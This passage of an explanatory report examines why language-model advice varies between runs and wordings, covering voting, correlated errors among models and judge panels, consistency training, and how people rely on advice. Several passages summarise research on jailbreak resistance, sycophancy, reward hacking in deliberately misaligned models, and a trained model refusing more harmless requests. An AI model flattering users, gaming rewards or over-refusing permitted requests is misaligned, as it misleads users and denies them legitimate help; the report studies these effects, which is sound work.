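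Ding's results suggest more caution about comparing answers from different models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14, compared with about 5 expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, an excess that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were wrong on six questions.

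The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions Llama got right, while Ding's figures cover only questions both models got wrong. If GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions, as it was overall, Sonnet made the same error on roughly four in ten of those. That is still well above 9.6%, perhaps because the questions were harder and had only three possible wrong answers each. A second model can catch errors that reruns miss, but agreement between two models is not independent confirmation.

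### Advice with no answer to check

These tests all need an answer key, but much advice has none, or none until years later. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, therefore ask how far a recommendation holds up when the question changes. They call this property *epistemic warrant* and estimate it with a *reliance certificate*, which records how a model behaves in four tiers of tests. One of their examples is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

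| Tier | What changes | Tests per question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | 10 | The same question again |
| T1 | Only the presentation | About 4 | The tablet comes first |
| T2 | The situation becomes narrower | 8 | Engineering students |
| T3 | The situation becomes broader or shifts to a related one | 8 | High-school students |

The model first gives a reference recommendation, and any test that leads to the other option counts as a reversal. (If a T1 test asks which option is worse, the answer should switch, so the researchers count it as a reversal if it doesn't.) The reversals determine the category:

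- **No Warrant:** at least one reversal in T0 or T1.
- **Conditional Warrant:** none in T0 or T1, but at least one in T2.
- **Basic Warrant:** none in T0 to T2, but at least one in T3.
- **Strong Warrant:** no reversals.

The user's next step depends on the category. If the laptop recommendation has Conditional Warrant, she should find out what the student studies before following it. If it has Basic Warrant, she can follow it for a college student but shouldn't assume it also applies to his younger sister. If it has No Warrant, the two options may be about equally good, and she needs some other reason to prefer either one.

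The rule is strict because a single reversal at T0 results in No Warrant. A model that gives its reference recommendation in 95% of runs would fail T0 40% of the time. But the certificate can also miss substantial variation, since a model that gives its reference recommendation in only 80% of runs would pass T0 11% of the time.

To validate the certificate, Vardi and Sedoc wrote 100 either-or questions on 22 everyday and professional topics and tested seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol got Strong Warrant on 36 questions and No Warrant on 25, while Llama 3.1 8B got Strong Warrant on 15 and No Warrant on 81. The researchers also collected about 21 human answers to each question and measured consensus as

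consensus = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who chose each option. A split of 16 to 5 gives 0.52. The reasoning is that people who picture different situations will disagree if the best choice depends on the situation, so recommendations with stronger warrant should also attract more human agreement.

The table shows rank correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The last two columns show how strongly a low rate of reversals in one tier correlated with human consensus.

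| Model | Warrant and consensus | Warrant and stated confidence | T0 alone and consensus | T1 alone and consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
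| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

Warrant was significantly related to consensus for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. For Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing how the question was presented helped predict whether people would agree, while repeating it unchanged helped almost not at all. Adding T1 to T0 significantly improved predictions of consensus for six models, and adding T2 improved them further for four. T3 made no significant difference for any model, though few recommendations got far enough for it to matter.

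Stated confidence overlapped with warrant but couldn't replace it. Asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat venue, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.3 70B reported 100% confidence, but both failed T0 and T1. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its recommendation passed every test. For five of the seven models, adding warrant to stated confidence significantly improved the prediction of human consensus.

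### From stable advice to reliable advice

Human consensus is a weak substitute for correctness, because people can agree on a mistake or disagree about something experts know. Participants split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person. Both Claude models got Strong Warrant on that question, and three other models got Basic Warrant. The question looks more like a factual one that many people can't answer than a matter of preference, so the low consensus is little evidence against the models.

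A second test came closer to measuring whether stable advice is good advice. Vardi and Sedoc assembled 40 questions on subjects such as hiring and sourcing. Experts wrote the questions or checked their intended warrant category before any model answered. GPT-5.6 Sol's category matched the intended one on 60% of the questions and GPT-4.1 nano's on 30%, compared with 25% expected from random assignment. The experts also named the better option for 30 of the questions. Whenever any of the six models tested was rated above No Warrant on one of these 30, it recommended the option the experts had chosen.

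That is encouraging, but the set is small. To judge the certificate, we also need to know how often the unstable recommendations matched the experts, because if nearly all of them did, the questions were simply easy.

The certificate would also fail completely with what Vardi and Sedoc call a "stubborn" model, which never changes its recommendation and so gets Strong Warrant on everything. They suggest testing a model on varied questions before deployment to see whether it always gets the same category. This would detect a model that never changes its recommendation on any topic, but not one that always gives the same wrong advice about blood thinners and sensible advice about everything else. Passing all four tiers is therefore a reason to think a recommendation doesn't depend on chance or wording. To rely on it, a user also needs evidence that the model is usually right on questions of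 that kind.

### How much weight one answer deserves

For numerical advice, we can calculate how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Suppose an investor is deciding what share of her savings to put in stocks. Her own estimates have an error variance of 100, so they typically miss the best share by about 10 percentage points. The model's error has two parts. *Persistent error*, with a variance of 25, is the same in every run of a question but differs between questions. *Run noise*, with a variance of 75, changes with every run.

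She combines the two estimates by giving the advice a weight w:

final estimate = w × advice + (1 − w) × own estimate

If she averages n runs, the variance of the advice is V = 25 + 75/n, because averaging reduces only the run noise. If neither estimate is too high or too low on average and their errors are independent, the error variance of the combination is

w² × V + (1 − w)² × 100

This is smallest where its derivative, 2wV − 2(1 − w) × 100, equals zero, which gives

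best weight = 100 / (100 + V)

| Runs averaged | Error variance of the advice | Best weight on the advice | Error variance of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.71 | 29 |
| 20 | 28.75 | 0.78 | 22 |
| Unlimited | 25 | 0.80 | 20 |

If her own estimate is 40% in stocks and a single run recommends 60%, she should choose 50%. If 60% is the mean of five runs, she should choose about 54%. The weight on the runs' mean never rises above 0.80, however many runs she averages, because her own estimate helps correct the persistent error.

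The best weight for a stable model's answer can be lower than for a noisy one's. If a model had no run noise but a persistent error variance of 225, every run would give the same number, and the best weight would be 100 / 325, or 0.31. An investor who took the matching answers as proof and relied on them alone would have an error variance of 225, more than twice the 100 of her own estimate.

The independence assumption has two parts. The noise must be independent between runs, which is why each run needs a fresh session. The investor's errors must also be unrelated to the model's, and they may not be if both rely on the same popular articles. If the covariance between the two errors is C, the best weight becomes

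(100 − C) / (100 + V − 2C)

If the correlation between her error and the model's persistent error is 0.6, then C = 0.6 × 10 × 5 = 30. With five runs, the best weight on the advice rises to 0.88, but the error variance of the combined estimate is 39 instead of 29. Following the five-run average alone would give 40, so her own estimate now adds almost no accuracy.

The investor can estimate the run noise by asking the same question several times. To estimate the persistent error, and how closely it matches her own mistakes, she needs a set of similar questions with known answers.

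## Ways to reduce the variation and what they leave behind

An investor who averages a model's answers over several runs reduces the random variation but keeps the errors the model makes every time. Other remedies also remove only part of the variation, and most don't correct those errors either.

### Making one answer repeatable

A low temperature, a fixed seed and a batch-invariant server help a model produce the same text each time it gets the same prompt. But *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) concludes that simple sampling adjustments can't make a model consistent when the prompt is reworded.

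Repeatable output helps a developer trace a bug or an auditor rerun a test, but the repeatable answer may not be the one the model gives most often across runs. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, using PaLM, a large Google model of the time. PaLM solved 56.5% of a set of grade-school math problems when it took the most likely token at every step, as software does at temperature 0. It solved 74.4% when the researchers took the most common answer from 40 runs at temperature 0.7. So on at least 17.9% of the problems, the most common answer was right and the answer from the most likely tokens was wrong.

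Low temperature also hides how close the alternatives were. A model can recommend restarting in every run whether it gives that answer a slightly higher probability than the alternatives or a much higher one. A hospital that lowers the temperature because the answers kept changing loses its evidence that the question was close.

### Voting over several runs

Wang and colleagues called their method *self-consistency*. The model reasons through the question step by step many times, and software picks the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The method relies on correct runs agreeing with each other while mistaken runs give different wrong answers. If 40% of runs give the right answer and four wrong answers get 15% each, the right answer will win with enough runs. If the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, that answer will usually win.

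With two options and a probability p that each run is right, a majority of five is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover three, four and five right answers.

| One run is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right | Two single runs disagree | Two majorities of 5 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | 32% | 11% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% | 42% | 27% |
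| 60% | 68% | 85% | 48% | 43% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 48% | 43% |
| 30% | 16% | 2% | 42% | 27% |

Taking the majority answer from five runs raises accuracy to 84% when single runs are right 70% of the time, but lowers it to 32% when they are right 40% of the time. The advice becomes more consistent in both cases, so a user can't tell from that whether voting helped. Consistency improves least when the runs are closely divided. At a 60/40 split, two five-run votes disagree almost as often as two single runs do.

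Voting can raise one model's accuracy and lower another's, even if both have the same average accuracy. Suppose a model is right in 60% of runs on every question. A majority vote over five runs raises its accuracy to 68%. A second model also averages 60%, but is right in 90% of runs on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. The same vote lowers its accuracy to 58%, because it loses more on the hard half than it gains on the easy half.

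In real models, voting over repeated runs helps on some questions and hurts on others. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over all 64 runs lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a few questions by as much as 70 percentage points. The count of harmed questions includes small losses, such as a fall from 5% to 0, so it makes voting look worse than it is for someone who asks many questions. Bahuguna also tried voting only when the first eight runs showed weak agreement, which saved about a third of the runs but didn't improve accuracy.

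Weighting the votes doesn't seem to help much either. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to runs in which the model seemed more confident. Across eight models and five sets of questions, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain count. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

Strong models have less to gain from voting on questions they already answer well. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that 15 runs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a mathematics test from 98% to 99.6%, using about 15 times as many tokens. Loo considers the gain too small for the extra tokens, but it removed four fifths of the remaining errors, which could well justify them when the question is about a drug dose. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, 20 runs improved the accuracy of the smaller Gemini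 2.5 Flash-Lite by 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 250. With so few questions, the accuracy drops that Loo saw at high numbers of runs may be chance. Another model also picked the final answer from the runs, which could have added errors.

Many of the repeat runs are avoidable. Loo cites a 2023 method by Aggarwal and colleagues that stops sampling once the answers converge. It cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 7.9 and reduced accuracy by less than 0.1%. A service could stop after three matching answers on an easy question and do more runs when the answers disagree.

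Some systems have a model check the majority answer and replace it if it fails the check. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separately counts *rescues*, where the replacement corrects a wrong answer, and *regressions*, where it changes a right answer to a wrong one. A method with 30 rescues and 25 regressions adds only five right answers overall, and it gives wrong answers to 25 people who would otherwise have received right ones.

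Voting also needs answers that a program can count. Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, so someone who wants a vote on written advice must first group the responses by what they recommend. The vote then covers only the recommendation and can't correct an error elsewhere in the winning answer, such as a wrong dose.

### When another model helps more than another run

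The earlier calculation for averaged advice is a special case of a general formula. Suppose each of n estimates has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging more estimates shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². The investor's model had a persistent error variance of 25 and a run noise variance of 75, so σ² is 100 and ρ is 0.25. The mean of five runs therefore has an error variance of 100 × (0.25 + 0.75/5) = 40, as before.

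Suppose she instead asks five equally accurate models once each, and the errors in any two of their answers have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the mean falls to 100 × (0.1 + 0.9/5) = 28, slightly better than the 28.75 she would get from 20 runs of one model. Adding more models could bring it close to 10, while more runs of one model could never bring it below 25. Using several models helps because some of their persistent errors differ in direction and cancel. If the models all make the same persistent errors, the correlation stays at 0.25 and asking five models is no better than asking one model five times.

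The formula also gives a number of *effective votes*, the number of independent estimates that would be equally informative:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here, five runs of one model are worth 2.5 independent estimates, and one run from each of five models is worth 3.6.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. In a second comparison, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

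More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because strong models fail mainly on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how such overlap affects a panel of model judges. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more equally correlated judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

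The panel was right on 72% of 1,000 items. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But a different task, choosing the better of two answers, gave a similar figure, 2.0 effective votes.

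The best single judge did about as well as the panel on these items and better on two other sets, but an overseer has to know which judge is best. Qwen3-32B was the best on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, the panel beat every individual judge, although its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The errors of judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so an overseer gains more from adding a new family than from adding another version of a model she already uses.

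*Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family one vote, so that five versions of one model can't outvote two unrelated ones. This makes no difference if every family has the same number of models, and it can't remove errors that all families share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the error that remains after a vote among unlimited models with equal accuracy a:

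remaining error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, which determine whether each model is right. If every model is right 70% of the time and ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited panel is wrong 23% of the time.

Some reports of correlated errors need more caution, because errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no events, found an average error correlation of 0.77, and concluded that the three models act as a single oracle with noise. But each error is a forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happen and two forecasters pick unrelated numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors will have a correlation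 of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. The figure of 0.77 therefore doesn't show how much the models' reasoning overlaps.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant differences

Developers can also try to remove the effect of wording from the model itself through *consistency training*, which trains a model to respond alike to prompts that should get the same response. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested two versions of this method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In both, they paired a prompt with a copy that added an irrelevant cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer.

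One method records the model's answer to a clean prompt and trains the model to give the same answer to an altered version of that prompt. Another trains the model's internal activity on the altered prompt to match its activity on the clean one. Neither method needs people to write correct answers, because the training targets come from the model itself.

With the first method, Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong suggestion on 79.5% of questions, up from 67.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. The method had a much larger effect on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On one test, the share that succeeded against Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

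However, after training, Gemini also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. The share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% on one test and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another. The researchers expect adding examples of harmless requests to the training would fix this. The second method caused fewer such refusals overall but stopped far fewer jailbreaks.

These tests measured resistance to misleading cues, which is different from giving the same advice under neutral rewordings. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) directly measured flips, where rewording a question changes the answer, in MedGemma-4B, a small model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For one image, the model strongly favored "yes" when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs) but leaned toward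 "no" when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" Considering only those two answers, the probability of "yes" fell from over 99.9% to 35%, so the answer wasn't a close call under the first wording.

When the researchers trained the model only to be consistent, it learned to answer "yes" to everything. That is perfectly consistent, but its accuracy fell to chance. They then added a penalty for wrong answers:

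training loss = difference between the answers to two wordings + λ × error on the right answer

The weight λ sets how much accuracy matters in the loss. Training with this loss cut the flip rate on 158 questions from 14.6% (23 questions) to 4.4% (7 questions). Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, which could be chance. On X-rays from another collection, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. The training needed known right answers, which much advice doesn't have.

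Consistency training without an answer key can reinforce bad behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) but usually increased sycophancy (agreement with a user's mistaken claims). Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of the training runs, depending on the method.

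Africa and Mani explain when selecting among a model's own answers for training increases sycophancy. Suppose a developer generates three answers, keeps the one in which the model is most confident, and trains on it. If confident answers are sycophantic more often than hesitant ones, the training makes the model more sycophantic, and generating more candidates increases the effect. If confident answers are sycophantic less often, the selection helps. Africa and Mani's experiments suggest that training on the model's own answers had a large effect even without this selection.

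The sycophancy result seems to contradict the one from Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, since both teams tested the same two cue-based methods. One difference is that the DeepMind team began with models that mostly behaved well on clean prompts. They warn that their methods could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

The training can also affect behavior it did not target, for better or worse. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), training Gemma 3 27B on jailbreaks cut its score on a measure of sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42, although the training included no examples of sycophancy. But training a model to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure backfired on dangerous requests it should have refused. General capability barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

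### Standard questions and retrieved guidelines

A hospital could reduce the effect of wording without changing the model by replacing the free-text box with a form that asks for the patient's age, bleeding site, stroke risk and current drugs in a fixed order. The daughter and the ward doctor would then send almost the same prompt if they entered the same facts. The model's answer can still vary between runs, even when the prompt is identical.

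Forms can also leave out facts that matter. Konzmann and colleagues describe a study in which a model often disagreed with cancer specialists because the structured prompt had no place for details such as frailty or limited local resources. Asking a follow-up question is often better than adding another fixed field. In the test with investors, asking the client why her answer had changed removed nearly all the unwanted shift in the advice.

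Retrieving guidelines addresses a different cause of variation, the model's imperfect memory of them. Software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In one breast cancer study that Konzmann and colleagues review, a chatbot based on Claude 2 was 89% accurate with the guidelines in its prompt, compared with 86% for Claude 2 alone. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the guidelines made answers change less often between runs.

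Retrieval can even add variation. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) found that rewordings of one question often retrieved entirely different documents. The study therefore also tested the model with the same documents for every wording, to separate the search engine's inconsistency from the model's. A hospital could similarly choose the guideline from the recorded diagnosis instead of the doctor's phrasing. The advice could still vary in cases where the guideline allows either choice.

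### Should everyone get the same advice?

Some variation may be worth keeping. Conflicting answers can show a user that a question is close, and they can reveal an option she hadn't considered. If the advice is uniform, people who ask the same question also get the same mistakes, which matters when millions of people use the same few models.

A service could keep the first two benefits, the warning and the alternative, while giving everyone the same advice. It could give every doctor with the same case the model's most common recommendation and report how the runs split, so that the recommendation a doctor gets doesn't depend on chance.

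The concern about shared mistakes is harder to answer. Suppose a million people ask the same kind of question, all with the same right answer, and a model gives one answer to 80% of them and a different answer to the other 20%. Suppose also that the model's more common answer is right for 80% of such kinds of question. The table shows how many people get wrong advice.

| | Usual answer is right | Usual answer is wrong | Average |
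|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the usual answer | 0 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Everyone gets one random run | 200,000 | 800,000 | 320,000 |

Random runs prevent everyone from being wrong at once, but they increase the average number of errors by 60%. They also give little protection when the usual answer is wrong, because 800,000 people still get wrong advice. As in the German voting study, run-to-run noise doesn't correct a bias that all the runs share.

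Kim and colleagues simulated the effects of shared judgment in hiring. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model and the same job description, they would choose the same quarter, and the other 75% would get none. Some of these applicants may simply have been unqualified, but any who were wrongly rejected would have no other firm to turn to.

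A second simulation gave each firm one job to fill and let applicants choose between offers. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, because the favored applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job when all firms used the same model, but about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. Verdicts that vary from run to run similarly favor people who have time to keep asking for a new one.

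It is less clear whether shared errors already spread through the advice people take. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open before and after ChatGPT launched. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' views, but their movement toward the true outcome explained the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and experienced forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

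The strongest argument against variation is that equal cases deserve equal advice. If two patients with the same ulcer and the same stroke risk get opposite advice because the model drew a different token, neither could accept that as a reason. This argument applies most to doses, exam marks, benefit claims and safety checks, where people are entitled to the same standard and an error in one person's case does little to change the harm from an error in another's. In these uses, a service should remove the random variation and test the shared answer carefully, because any mistake in it will reach everyone.

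Variation is easier to justify where identical choices themselves cause harm. If a million savers follow the same advice to sell a fund, their sales push down the price each gets. Variation also helps where people want a range of options, as with gift ideas or research topics. Even then, deliberate variety is usually better than random variation. A financial service can offer several sound portfolios and explain the differences, and a group of employers can use screening methods that look for different strengths.

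## Whether people adjust their reliance

Most people who ask a model for advice get one answer, and experiments suggest that many of them follow whichever answer they happen to get. Showing people several conflicting answers can make them more cautious, but this helps only if they become more cautious about wrong answers than about right ones.

### When people see only one answer

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested what happens when a model gives different people opposite advice. In December 2022, they asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. They kept three of each and showed each participant one of the six before asking about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version,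 someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop it only by pushing a stranger into its path.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found that in the bridge version of the trolley problem, 63% of participants judged it right to push the stranger when ChatGPT's answer favored pushing him, compared with 25% when the answer opposed it. At least 38% of people would therefore have judged differently if they had received the other answer. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a human moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%.

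Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without any advice. That figure alone doesn't prove they underestimated the advice's influence. If the share who would push the stranger without advice is between 25% and 63%, the advice could have changed as few as 19% of judgments on average, about the share who admitted to it. Participants' answers about what they would have decided without advice are better evidence. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, these answers should have been the same in both groups. Instead they differed significantly, and in three of four comparisons they differed at least as much as the actual judgments did.

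The researchers analyzed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. People who read carelessly are probably less affected by what they read, so the average influence on all users may be smaller than the study found.

The follow-up experiment had 1,269 participants and used only the bridge version. The researchers removed the arguments from some answers, leaving only the recommendation. ChatGPT's advice produced a split of 70% to 27% with arguments and 77% to 23% without them, so the arguments had no detectable added effect. Participants who followed the advice also rated it more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than a moral adviser, although the text was identical. The researchers suggest that people take advice to escape a hard choice and justify it afterwards.

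*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added two everyday decisions and a group that received no advice. In the first of two studies, 111 Japanese adults decided without advice. In the second, 1,814 others each made one decision after reading a recommendation for one of the two options. The recommendation was attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. Cramér's V in the table measures how strongly the choice depended on the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

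| Decision | Choice without advice | Cramér's V | What did not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | 50.5% in favor | 0.26 | Advice moved choices in both directions |
| Push the stranger | 22.5% in favor | 0.09 | No significant effect of any advice |
| ¥90,000 now or ¥100,000 in a year | 50.5% took ¥90,000 | 0.20 | ChatGPT's advice to take the money now |
| Male surgeon with 20 years' experience or female surgeon with 30 | 21.6% chose the man | 0.35 | Advice to choose the woman changed little |

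The bridge result contradicts the American experiments. Ikeda suggests that arguments can't overcome people's strong aversion to pushing someone, perhaps especially in Japan. The American analyses also kept only people who remembered the advice, which would make its effect look larger. Another weakness is that the group without advice answered a separate survey, alongside other questionnaires.

People who said they find decisions difficult were more likely to change their choice after reading advice. Their trust in AI did not predict whether they changed it, so a warning that lowers trust in AI might not protect the people whom advice influences most.

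Ikeda asked GPT-4 to argue for each option, so the study doesn't show how often a model contradicts itself. Together, the experiments show that reversing the advice often reverses people's decisions. They can't show whether people follow good advice more readily than bad advice, because most of the questions have no agreed right answer.

### Following less and choosing better

When there is a right answer, a person can lose accuracy by following the model too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases. The usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes these problems. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate them in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

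Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 100 cases with two options each, so exactly one of them is right in each case. The model is right in 60 cases and the doctor in 40. The doctor can see whether ten runs of the model agree. All ten agree in 50 cases, and the model is right in 45 of these. In the other 50 the runs are split, and the model's most common answer is right in only 15.

Someone who ignores the runs can do no better than follow the model every time, which gives 60 right decisions. Guo and colleagues call this the *rational baseline*. An ideal decision-maker would follow the model when its runs agree and the doctor when they are split, which gives 45 + 35 = 80. This is the *rational benchmark*. The difference of 20 is the most that using the extra information can add, and it serves as the unit for two losses:

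reliance loss = (benchmark − best possible result at the person's own rate of following) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best possible result at that rate − actual result) / (benchmark − baseline)

The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the model. A doctor who follows it in 90 of the 100 cases can get at most 64 right, by following it in all 50 unanimous cases and 40 of the split ones. If she ignores the runs and chooses the 90 at random, she gets 58 right on average.

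| What the doctor does | Right decisions | Best possible at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model in 90 cases chosen at random | 58 | 64 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Follows it in 50 cases chosen at random | 50 | 80 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Follows it in the 50 cases where its runs agree | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

A general warning that models are unreliable might move the doctor from the first row to the second. She would then make eight more mistakes than before, even though she would follow the model exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does. The warning would therefore look successful in an experiment that measured only how often people follow advice. To reach the third row, she has to use the disagreement between runs to decide which advice to follow.

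Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. They also followed it too often, but this caused very little of the loss. The original researchers had blamed over-reliance when explanations failed to improve results.

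In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. When participants were told how accurate the AI was, their reliance loss was about the same as when words in the review were highlighted, but their discrimination loss was smaller.

These calculations need each person's own answer before the advice and a realistic estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could know. The main estimates overstate what that decision-maker could know, because every case in the data is unique and the method treats its outcome as predictable from its details. This inflates the discrimination loss. A stricter estimate that groups similar cases supported the same conclusions.

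Many experiments don't record enough for the full calculation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of correct suggestions that people accept minus the share of wrong suggestions that they accept. Among 210 people who worked with an AI on a placement task, this gap ranged from 0.7 to 37.3 percentage points across five conditions. With a gap of 0.7, people accept wrong suggestions almost as often as correct ones. The measure doesn't show whether a person who rejects the advice has a better answer.

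### How confident an answer sounds

A reader with only one answer might still judge its reliability from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was correct. They compared these estimates with the models' own token probabilities. The table shows how well the estimates and the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

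| Model and questions | Model's token probabilities | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached readers. Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. These models are now old, and newer ones may convey uncertainty differently.

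In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write each explanation with low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). They then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's actual confidence. For these responses, participants' estimates were better on average and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate.

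The reason is probably that participants knew too little to improve on the model, since recognizing a bad answer helps only if the person has a better one or can find it. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39%. Even the doubtful answers were therefore worth following by the standard of Guo and colleagues.

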